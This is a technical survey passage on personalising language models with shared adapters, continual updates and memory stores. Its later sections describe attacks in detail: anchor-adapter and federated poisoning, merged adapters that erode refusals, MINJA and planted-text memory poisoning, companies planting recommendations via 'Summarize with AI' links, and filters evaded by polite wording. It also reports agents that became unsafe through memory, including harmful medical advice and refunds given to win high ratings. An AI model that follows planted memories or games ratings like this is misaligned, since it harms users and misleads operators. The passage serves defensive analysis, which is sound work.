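Methods that reuse other users' adapters reduce training and help people with short histories, but they weaken the isolation between users because one user's information can reach another.

Per-Pcs splits existing adapters into pieces and selects among them to assemble one for a new user, without further training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, short for Merge-then-Adapt, go a step further:

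1. Convert each user's history into a list of numbers and group users whose lists are similar.
2. Take the user with the longest history in each group as an anchor and train a LoRA on that person's data.
3. For a new user, find the two most similar anchors and average their adapters, giving more weight to the closer match.
4. Add the averaged adapter to the base model, freeze the result and train a rank-4 adapter on the new user's own data.

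The weight of anchor i for user u is

αᵢ = sim(u, i) / Σⱼ sim(u, j)

where sim measures how alike two histories are. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the two anchors get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100 users per task who had short histories.

| Method | Movie tags, accuracy | Product rating, mean error in stars (lower is better) | Headlines, ROUGE-1 |
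|---|---|---|---|
| User's own small adapter only | 0.292 | 0.351 | 0.176 |
| Merged anchors only | 0.361 | 0.234 | 0.237 |
| Both (MTA) | 0.444 | 0.198 | 0.240 |
| OPPU | 0.417 | 0.243 | 0.214 |
| Per-Pcs | 0.361 | 0.216 | 0.189 |

The accuracies are consistent with a movie test of 72 questions, which would make MTA's lead over OPPU two correct answers. A more informative result is in the first two rows, where users with little data of their own benefited more from other users' adapters than from their own. On headlines, adding the personal layer to the merged anchors improved the score by only 0.003.

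This makes anchors an attractive target. If the example service has 100 anchors and each user draws on two, the average anchor affects 2,000 people. An attacker can become an anchor by building the longest history in his group, which takes persistence but only one account. The caps that protect shared training don't help, because each anchor's adapter is trained on a single account's data. The operators could instead train each anchor on capped contributions from many people in the group, or pay known people to supply the data.

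Networks that generate adapters, such as Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork, have the same weakness, because poisoned examples in their training data could affect every adapter they later generate. Although each user gets a separate adapter, the network that generates it is shared, so operators should guard that network as carefully as the shared weights.

In federated training, each user's device trains on local data and sends only the resulting updates to a server, which combines them into a shared adapter. *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows that participants who train on harmful data can weaken the shared model's safeguards.

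*Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes adapters that behave harmlessly one at a time but produce harmful behaviour when someone merges a particular set of them, even without a trigger phrase. Testing each adapter separately can therefore miss the problem.

Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request with a margin of 1.0, and answers it if the margin falls below zero. A merged anchor adapter lowers the margin by 0.6, and so does the user's own adapter. With either adapter alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still refuses. With both, the margin is −0.2 and the model answers. In real networks, the combined effect of two updates isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

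The gate therefore has to test the combination that each user will get. With 100 anchors there are 4,950 possible pairs, and testing each pair with 100 harmful requests would take about as many requests as the service handles in half a day. That would cover only one weighting per pair, so each user's final model would still need its own short test.

### Restricting updates to what trusted adapters can do

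Instead of looking for bad examples or bad adapters, an operator can try to make bad updates impossible to express. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, starts from 196 public LoRAs for the model flan-t5-large and assumes that all of them are trustworthy. New training can only produce updates that combine the patterns found in this pool. In simplified form,

ΔW = M + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + c₁₂₈D₁₂₈

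M is the pool's average update, and each D is a direction in which its adapters differ. Training changes only the 128 numbers c₁ to c₁₂₈. At two bytes each, they take 256 bytes per user, so the example service would need about 26 megabytes plus one copy of the directions.

On clean classification data, this restricted training matched an ordinary LoRA. Polly then reversed the labels in the training data. The ordinary LoRA learned the wrong answers and fell to between 3% and 26% correct, while the restricted version stayed between 62% and 96% on tasks that the pool covered. The restricted version's training loss was also about 120 times higher on the corrupted data than on clean data, so an operator could use a high loss as a warning of corrupted data.

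A backdoor attacker who knew about the restriction and worked within it succeeded 8% of the time on one task, compared with 100% against an ordinary LoRA. On another task, where the behaviour the attacker wanted was already common in the pool, the success rate was 85%. According to Polly, two tasks suggest a pattern but don't establish it.

If the pattern holds, the defence would do little to stop the faulty database code. Plenty of honest programmers write that code, so adapters trained on their work probably contain the fault already. The restriction could also block legitimate lessons that the pool lacks. For example, public adapters are unlikely to contain the company's change from `get_invoice` to `fetch_invoice`. Polly found that unrestricted training does better on tasks the pool covers poorly.

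How much a pool can cover is uncertain. *LoRASpace* (2026) measured how much of each of 17 image-generation adapters lay within the span of the other 16. The average was 30% of the update's squared size, up from 10% with a pool of four. The personal text adapters in Sui and colleagues' study overlapped much more. Some of the uncovered part may not matter, since Polly estimates that 30% to 38% of an adapter's weight norm has no effect on the tasks tested. The operators of the example service would still have to measure coverage on their own users before relying on it.

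They would also need a trustworthy pool of adapters. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), public adapters usually reach users without formal review, and hidden behaviour is hard to see in the weights. Merge-then-Adapt's anchors would be a poor substitute because they come from whichever customers are most active.

### When a user's preferences change

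The first user may later move to a job where she has to explain her decisions, and start to want long answers. An adapter trained before then will keep shortening them. Retraining the adapter on everything she has ever written can make it worse.

Kim and Kim tested this with researchers' abstracts and customers' product reviews. For each task, they divided 100 users' histories into five periods and updated each user's adapter after every period. The base model was Gemma-3-4B-IT. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the abstracts.

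| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| OPPU, latest period only | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| OPPU, all data so far | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.351 |

On abstracts, the adapter that kept training on all past data drifted, and by the third period it did worse than no adapter at all. A likely cause is that it trained on the earliest abstracts again in every period, so it fitted them more and more closely. On reviews, the same method stayed roughly level, between 0.306 and 0.312.

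SPRInG trains on only part of the new data. It scores each new pair of request q and answer a by

S = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + α log p_base

where p_adapter and p_base are the probabilities that the model gives the user's answer with and without her current adapter. Kim and Kim use the average log-probability per word fragment, so that short answers don't get an advantage, and set α to 1. The first term is high when the adapter makes her real answer less likely, a sign that it has fallen behind. The second is low for text that the base model finds very improbable, which filters out gibberish.

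Here is an invented example for the first user after she changes jobs.

| New item | log p_base | log p_adapter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reply that she kept | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Short reply that she kept | −1.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| Garbled text pasted by mistake | −6.0 | −6.2 | −5.8 |

The long reply scores highest, so training moves the adapter towards her new preference. SPRInG trains only on the top 30% of each period's items.

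In a comparison without retrieval, this rule scored 0.324 on abstracts, against 0.300 for training on everything. Training on a random 30% scored 0.312, so half of the improvement came from training on less data. On reviews, the rule beat a random choice by only 0.001.

The 30% is also a share of whatever arrives, so the adapter trains every period even if the user hasn't changed. An operator who wants to save training runs could add a fixed threshold and skip the update when no item reaches it. The score doesn't protect against poisoning either, because a well-written hostile document that contradicts the adapter looks just like a new preference and may rank first. The operator therefore has to screen documents before scoring them.

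After each update, SPRInG scores the selected items again together with those already in a small store, and keeps the 50 that the adapter still handles worst. When a request arrives, it retrieves up to two of them, provided that they are relevant enough. The model then works out the next word fragment twice, with and without the retrieved items, and mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p = λ p_retrieved + (1 − λ) p_adapter

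Kim and Kim set λ to 0.5. Suppose the adapter alone gives `get_invoice` a probability of 0.85 and `fetch_invoice` 0.10, while the retrieved correction changes these to 0.05 and 0.90. The mixture gives 0.45 and 0.50, so the assistant writes the new name, `fetch_invoice`.

Running the model twice adds delay and cost. The relevance test reduces both for reviews, where only 41% of requests used retrieval, but it helps much less for abstracts, where 92% did. On both tasks, the stored items accounted for slightly more than half of SPRInG's gain over the unpersonalised model, and the adapter accounted for the rest.

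## Storing lessons as memory records

SPRInG combines an adapter with stored items, but an operator can also rely on stored text alone. The service then doesn't have to train anything for each user, and a new base model can use the old records unchanged. But the operator has to decide what the service stores, replaces and shows the model.

### From a correction to a record

Suppose an engineer at the company in our example tells the assistant that its script failed because `get_invoice` is now `fetch_invoice`. The lesson goes through five steps.

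1. Decide whether to write. After the conversation, a language model looks for anything that will matter later. The new name will, but a typing mistake in the same script won't.
2. Extract and store. The model writes a sentence that makes sense on its own: "At this company, `fetch_invoice` replaced `get_invoice` in March." The service saves it with its date, its source and the group that may retrieve it, here the company's 200 staff.
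3. Merge or replace. The service looks up similar records and finds "Use `get_invoice` to download an invoice." According to Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, the memory system Mem0 has four operations for this step: add a record, update one, delete one or do nothing. Here the right choice is to update the old record.
4. Retrieve. When a request arrives, an encoder turns it into a list of numbers, as it has already done for each record. The service ranks the records by how closely their numbers match those of the request.
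5. Place in the prompt. The service copies the best few records in front of the request and labels them as notes from earlier conversations.

The usual measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For a request q and a record h, it is

sim(q, h) = q · h / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose someone asks for a script that downloads last month's invoices. The record about `fetch_invoice` might score 0.7 and "Keep replies short" 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude the second record. Similarity search finds records on the same subject as the request, but a preference for short replies applies whatever the subject. The service should keep that preference in a profile that goes into every prompt.

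### Kinds of record

| Kind | Example | When the model sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim history | The engineer's whole conversation about the failed script | When a request resembles it | Long, and mostly irrelevant to the lesson |
| Written profile | "Back-end engineer. Prefers short answers." | With every request | Affects answers that have nothing to do with it |
| Extracted fact | "`fetch_invoice` replaced `get_invoice` in March." | When a request resembles it | The search may miss it, and it can go out of date |
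| Lesson an agent records about its own work | "List the billing system's commands before writing code for it." | When a task resembles the earlier one | May be wrong or too general |

Extraction saves space, but it can change the meaning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agents in a new one. The agents' notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on it less after the researchers edited the notes. If the engineer says he thinks the command has a new name, the record should keep his doubt and link to the original conversation so that someone can check it.

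### Agents that improve through memory alone

Zhou and colleagues built Memento, an agent that answers research questions by searching the web and using other tools. GPT-4.1 plans the work, and a second model, o4-mini in most tests, carries it out. After each task, the agent stores a case containing the task, the plan and whether it succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves the cases with the most similar tasks, including failures, and puts them in the planner's prompt.

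A second version learns which cases are useful. A small network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it sees case c. If r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, training minimises

−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

This does change some parameters, but only in the retriever. Both language models stay frozen.

Adding the case memory raised average F1 from 59.9 to 66.6 on seven sets of research questions, and from 81.0 to 84.7 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Cases from four of the seven sets also improved results on the other three, by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The agent needed only a few cases, since in a separate comparison F1 was 64.5 when it retrieved four and 63.9 when it retrieved 32.

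The evidence that Memento keeps improving as it collects cases is weaker. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4% with the learned retriever, but it also rose from 78.7% to 84.5% without any case memory. Most of the improvement across rounds therefore came from something other than the memory, and the benefit of using memory shrank from 1.8 percentage points to 1.0.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores general lessons instead of whole cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays three roles: it attempts a task, looks for lessons in the attempt and writes them as short entries. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the existing list and removes near-duplicates, so the language model never rewrites the whole list.

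On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated email, file and other applications, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 56.1, or to 59.5 with a warm-up on separate training tasks. It saw no correct answers and learned from signals such as whether its code ran.

ACE did worse when it had no reliable feedback. On a test of labelling terms in financial documents, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when ACE could see the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it couldn't. Like a wrong label, the example service's faulty database pattern doesn't make a program crash, so an agent that learns from whether its code runs could record that pattern as a success.

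*ReasoningBank* (2025) also distils lessons from an agent's successes and failures. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further by improving the procedure that builds the context, and reports training 13.6 times faster than ACE.

An operator can't count on gains as large as ACE's. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested ACE on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, without giving it the correct answers. It scored 52%, the same as no memory, while simply putting records of past attempts in the prompt scored 59%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored 74%, compared with 68% for no memory and 66% for the full set of records.

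### What memory does well and badly

Memory is best suited to facts, which take effect quickly once stored and stay easy to correct. Deleting a single bad record can improve an agent's behavior. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that one stored procedure made a shopping agent click through page after page of results instead of buying, and that deleting it raised the agent's success rate.

Missed retrievals add up, though. If the company's staff make 100 requests a day that need the new command name and the search finds it 95% of the time, five scripts a day will still contain the old name.

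Records also take up space in the prompt. If each request carries 2,000 tokens of them, the example service processes two billion extra tokens a day. Caching can cut the cost. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, the cache supplied 91.8% of input tokens, which reduced the input bill by 82.6%. ACE's list of lessons changes little between requests, so the service can reuse the processed text. Records chosen separately for each request are harder to reuse, so the service should place them after the parts of the prompt that stay the same.

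Skills are harder to store. A note helps only if the model is already able to follow it. The note "Never paste a visitor's text into a database command" would probably fix much of the faulty code, because a model trained on a lot of code should be able to write the safe version. But a note can't give a weak model the ability to carry out a long proof, and some skills consist of many small judgements that nobody can write down.

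### Can context replace weight updates?

Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, presents the case for relying on context, then argues against it. The argument for context is that people often take six months to become productive in a job, so if a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) could hold those six months of experience, the model could learn the job without any change to its weights.

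Patel replies that adding to the context with every lesson and every user doesn't scale. He also argues that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise, and that models tend to do worse with very long contexts. He quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones.

The example service shows the size of the storage problem. A user who sends ten requests a day, with 2,000 tokens in each exchange, produces 2.6 million tokens in 130 working days. Transformer puts the longest context windows at around one to two million. To avoid processing the history again for each request, the service would also have to save the model's intermediate results. In Llama-3.1-8B these are two sets of 1,024 numbers per token in each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number:

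2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token

For one user's 2.6 million tokens, this comes to about 341 gigabytes, roughly as much as the small adapters of all 100,000 users combined. Compression would reduce the size, but probably not enough to keep every user's full history ready for use.

Transformer lists several researchers who share Patel's view that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle, including OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, expects a major change in how developers build language models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says a model would have to collect its own training data from new experience and learn from it without overwriting what it already knew.

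On the other side, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. Amodei has suggested that the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the statements Transformer reports, neither Amodei nor Douglas says whether the solution will lie in the context or in the weights.

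The example service can avoid much of the storage problem by retrieving a few records instead of keeping the whole history in the prompt. The quality of its answers then depends on those records, which can get worse even if the model never changes.

### Drift in a frozen model

Zhang, Lin and colleagues began with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them and revise those lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, the model solved only 10 of the 19 puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19.

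Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, so the team also ran a set of 33 puzzles ten times. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. In another experiment, stronger models managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 started at 78%, peaked at 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. Its memory was still useful at the end, though less than at its peak.

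The lessons got worse partly because the models combined tasks that only looked alike, and partly because they dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. At the example company, "Use `fetch_invoice` in the new billing system" might become "Use `fetch_invoice`", which would break code for a team still using the old system. Lin, Hao and colleagues also cite work in which consolidating experiences in a different order changed later behaviour, even though each experience was valid.

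Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it wrote new lessons, to find out which part of the update caused the damage.

| Update method | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
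| Keep the full records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing rewriting gained only 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20, although the team describes rewriting as the most damaging step. Early mistakes seem to have influenced what the model wrote next, so an operator should keep the original conversations and write new lessons from them rather than from older summaries.

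A single rewrite can also destroy a memory store. Zhang, Hu and colleagues observed this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrites all of its notes at each update. At one step the notes contained 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. A simple gate that rejects any update removing a large part of the store would prevent this.

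### Experience that weakens safety

The computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after deployment, according to *Transformer*. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tests can also stop being valid when only the memory changes.

In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B completed three rounds of software repair tasks and summarised the strategies that worked. When then asked to write malicious code, it refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory and 54.4% with those strategies in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

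Shao and colleagues suggest that the agent relied too heavily on past experience without checking whether it fitted the new request. That seems plausible, since the strategies were all about completing coding tasks. But the experiment compared the agent with one that had no memory, so it can't separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of a longer prompt. A control with the same amount of unrelated text would help.

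In a second set of tests, the researchers wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had usually earned good feedback. A medical agent with such a history told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Across seven models, agents with these histories chose actions that harmed the user or the business in about 72% of cases, while agents without memory never did. The researchers designed the histories to tempt the agents, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary memories cause harm.

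A simulation of 100 customer service conversations shows how the problem can start. The agent's safety stayed stable until round 60, then collapsed after the agent had refunded an unreasonable customer and received a high rating. The agent had learned to connect refunds with good ratings. The team tested it with only ten questions every ten rounds, but the logs support this explanation. An operator who reviews a memory store once a month could easily miss such a change.

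### What a profile does to the answers

An accurate memory can still make answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same questions with no personal information, with a user profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, health, emotional state and preferences.

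The study gives three scores from 0 to 100.

- For irrelevant personalisation, a judge model rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the team rescales the rating. An answer scores 100 if it contains no unnecessary personal details.
- For narrowed preferences, the score is the share of the options useful to that user that the answer includes.
- For sycophancy, a judge rates how far the answer drifts towards the user's preferences compared with a general answer. Less drift earns a higher score.

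The study reports average declines of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are drops in points on the three scales, so the last figure doesn't mean that 61.7% of answers became sycophantic. The following scores are averages of the study's results for the 13 models.

| Score (higher is better) | No personal information | Profile | Retrieved conversations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details | 100.0 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
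| Including useful options | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Resisting sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The profile caused most of the problems. Retrieved conversations rarely led to irrelevant personal details, though they did narrow the options. Results also varied widely between models. With both the profile and retrieved conversations, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 for avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

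The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using synthetic retrieved conversations that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. A real memory will sometimes contain what the model needs. Adapting to a user can also be useful even when it lowers one of these scores, and Wang, Wu and colleagues found that people's ratings of usefulness didn't fall in proportion. Still, the preferences clearly affected the answers, since 94.8% of the sycophantic ones switched to the opposite side when the team reversed the preference in a profile.

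### Limiting the side effects

Wang, Wu and colleagues asked the model, before it answered, whether it needed the profile and the retrieved conversations. Averaged over five models, the score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53 to 91. The score for including useful options rose only from 35 to 43, and the score for resisting sycophancy rose from 12 to 40. The same models scored 81 on both of these last two measures when they had no personal information. Asking the question stops a model from mentioning someone's age or job, but those details can still influence what it recommends.

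It is safer to leave the profile out of the prompt unless the request needs it, because text the model never receives can't influence it. The service could include one line about reply length in every prompt and add health or financial details only when a request concerns them. The study used full profiles, so it doesn't show how much harm a single line would do.

Shao and colleagues added one instruction telling the agent to use its memories as references and make its own decision. The coding agent then refused 66.9% of malicious requests, up from 54.4%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the shortcut tests, the share of harmful choices fell from about 72% to 51%. The instruction made the agents safer, but they remained much less safe than they were without memory.

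Expiry removes records that are no longer useful. MemoryBank, which Zhou and colleagues describe, lets old and rarely used records fade and strengthens relevant ones. A simple rule could give each record the weight

e^(−t/S)

where t is the number of days since its last use and S is the number of days it takes to fade to about 37%. With S set to 30, a record that nobody has used for 90 days has a weight of 0.05. That would suit a note about last month's project, but if the company's staff download invoices only once a quarter, the service would forget `fetch_invoice` just before they needed it. A fact like this should last until someone changes it or a check shows that it is wrong.

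There is little direct evidence on how well expiry by age works. The closest result here comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which GPT-5.4 scored 64.0% when it could both add and delete lessons and 50.0% when it could only add them. The model chose which lessons to delete, so the result supports pruning in general rather than a time limit.

Operators can also answer some requests twice, once with memory and once without. Wang, Wu and colleagues used this comparison to measure the side effects, but didn't test it as a defence. The example service could do this for 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, without showing users the second answer. Reviewers or a judge model would look for irrelevant personal details, missing options and unjustified agreement. For coding tasks, the service could run the code from both answers and count the failures. In the puzzle experiment, this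 check would have shown that GPT-5.5 did worse with memory than without it.

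## Poisoning memory and defending it

Ordinary updates can spoil a memory store, but an attacker can also plant a false record. Poisoning the shared weights through ratings takes many thumbs-ups and a training run, but a single false record in memory can be enough if the service retrieves it at the right moment.

A hostile prompt works only while it is in the model's context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that a memory attack needs just one successful write, because the service then puts the record into later prompts. The text also looks more trustworthy once it has been stored. Suppose an engineer asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's guide, which falsely says that the company's invoices have moved to another server. While the guide is open, she may notice the mistake. Three weeks later she asks for an invoice script, and the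 false address appears among the saved notes from earlier conversations, next to things she really said. Dash and colleagues found no robust way in current agents to track where a stored entry came from.

### Three ways in

An attacker can write to a memory store he shares with his victims, plant text in something the assistant will read, or edit the store directly.

Editing an agent's memory directly requires the most access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites AgentPoison, an earlier attack that inserts records into the memory and activates them with a special phrase in a later request. On the example service, only an employee or someone who had broken into the database could insert such records, so the defence is ordinary access control.

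In our example, the company's 200 staff share one memory store, so a dishonest employee could write a record that the other 199 retrieve. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such sharing in Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent in the chat program Slack that serves every member of a channel and builds up context for the whole channel. A private store for each user stops colleagues from writing to each other's memory, but the assistant still reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote.

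### Writing to a shared store

Dong and colleagues designed MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary account. The attacker asks about a particular patient or product and adds a false reason for treating it as a different one. The agent reasons from this false claim and stores the reasoning as an example for later use. The attacker repeats the question, removing more of the false reason each time, until the store holds a normal-looking question followed by bad reasoning. When the victim asks something similar, the agent retrieves the example and copies its reasoning. In the agents the paper considers, user feedback helps determine which records are kept, so the attacker can approve the poisoned ones.

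The team tested MINJA on GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that shop online, query hospital records and answer multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attempts to store a malicious record succeeded, and 76.8% of the attacks produced the reasoning the attacker wanted.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) repeats the attack on a health-record agent while varying what the memory store already held and how many records the agent retrieved. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

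| Store and retrieval limit | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store, 3 records | 62% | 53% |
| 6 genuine records in store, 3 retrieved | About 6% | 0% |
| 6 genuine records in store, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| 6 genuine records in store, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records in memory were enough to stop most attacks. Raising the number of hostile questions from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more records did. With a limit of ten retrieved records, GPT-4o-mini probably received the entire store of six genuine and four hostile records, and it still gave the right patient's data in most cases.

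Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack this way. That doesn't quite follow, because a hostile record has to outrank only the records that resemble the victim's question. Two of the six genuine records concerned the victim, and adding a million records about other patients might not have made the attack harder. Similarly, a company's store may hold dozens of notes about its billing system and none about a new supplier, so a hostile note about the supplier would have little to outrank. The test also used only one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the attack. The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A search by meaning could rank the hostile records differently.

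Still, a low retrieval limit is a cheap precaution, since Memento needed only a few retrieved cases.

### Planting text in what the assistant reads

An outsider can't talk to the victim's assistant, so he has to write something that the assistant will save to memory. Dash and colleagues divide these attacks into six classes. They ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the false instruction had reached the memory store, then asked a related question in a new session.

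In the table, "stored" is the share of attacks that left a false record. "Followed" is that share multiplied by the share of those records that changed the agent's behaviour in the later session.

| Attack class | How the false record gets in | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | The text tells the agent to remember something | 18% | 8% | 43% | 37% |
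| Conditional command | The text asks the agent to save something once the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 68% | 9% | 76% | 70% |
| Repetition | A claim appears so often that the agent keeps it when condensing a long session | 45% | 5% | 85% | 59% |
| Plausible fact | A false statement looks like useful knowledge | 8% | 0.5% | 65% | 27% |
| False precedent | The text describes a successful earlier task that never happened | 32% | 4% | 73% | 26% |
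| Poisoned procedure | The agent saves a hostile step as part of a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 36% |

Both agents ran on the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its stored memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The example service also includes a user's whole profile in every prompt, so it should accept profile entries only from that user.

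Other models may behave differently from GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues placed the hostile text in the prompt as a labelled block of outside data and told the agent not to trust it. In a real deployment, the text would arrive through a tool, perhaps without a warning.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested attacks delivered as emails and calendar invites. They gave five memory systems a simulated working week of messages, then sent each one hostile message and later made a normal request. The test covered 16 scenarios and four models, with five runs each. The agents stored about 98% of the hostile messages and acted on about 60% of them.

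The 98% is unsurprising, since most of these systems save nearly everything they receive. The 60% is more useful to an operator. ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past work, acted on between 28% and 63% of hostile messages, depending on the model, fewer than the systems that store facts. The team also tried a standard hostile prompt from another benchmark, designed to take effect immediately. It almost always failed against three of the five systems but succeeded 92% of the time against ExpeL. The standard prompt was not tailored to these scenarios, so the comparison favours the memory attack.

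Extracting facts before storing them gives some protection. Wang and colleagues argue in *MemPoison* that many earlier attacks fail against systems that do this, because extraction drops or rewrites the odd phrases those attacks depend on. An attack that reads like a useful fact doesn't depend on such phrases. Mem0 extracts facts, but it still stored most of the messages that Torres and colleagues sent.

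### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found such attempts outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

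These were ordinary businesses, not criminals. Several of the prompts promoted sources of health or financial advice. Free software for adding such buttons to a website is marketed as a way to get cited by AI systems. Microsoft saw the attempts but didn't measure how many succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some earlier attacks on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked.

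A private store limits each planted record to one user, but a popular page can plant the same record in many private stores. Suppose the assistants of 5,000 users of the example service read the same hostile page, and each user later asks a related question. At the average rates in Dash and colleagues' tests, about 270 of those users would get a changed answer if the assistants were like OpenClaw, and about 2,100 if they were like HERMES. By comparison, a poisoned record in the company's shared store reaches 200 users. Operators who give every user a private store should still search across stores for records with nearly the same wording and the same outside source.

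### Filters and trust scores

A content filter blocks incoming text that looks hostile. It can miss an attack or block something harmless, and Dash and colleagues measured both errors for four filters built to catch hostile prompts. The last two columns separate attacks with recognisable commands or patterns from those that read like ordinary content.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Recognisable attacks caught | Ordinary-looking attacks caught |
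|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |

PromptArmor did best, with a 70-billion-parameter model as its judge. If the example service reads 100,000 outside documents a day, 100 of them hostile, PromptArmor would catch 68 of those and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Training the filters on memory attacks helped only modestly. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 48%, but it then flagged 5% of harmless inputs. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than the original.

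Polite wording can get hostile messages past some filters. In Torres and colleagues' tests, PromptArmor running on a ChatGPT model caught 85% of the hostile messages that were orders but only 6% of those that were false claims or polite requests.

Better training may not solve this, because a false record can look just like a true one. The company's lesson that "`fetch_invoice` replaced `get_invoice` in March" is true and useful, but a false record could have the same wording with a different command in it. To tell them apart, the service has to check the claim or find out who made it.

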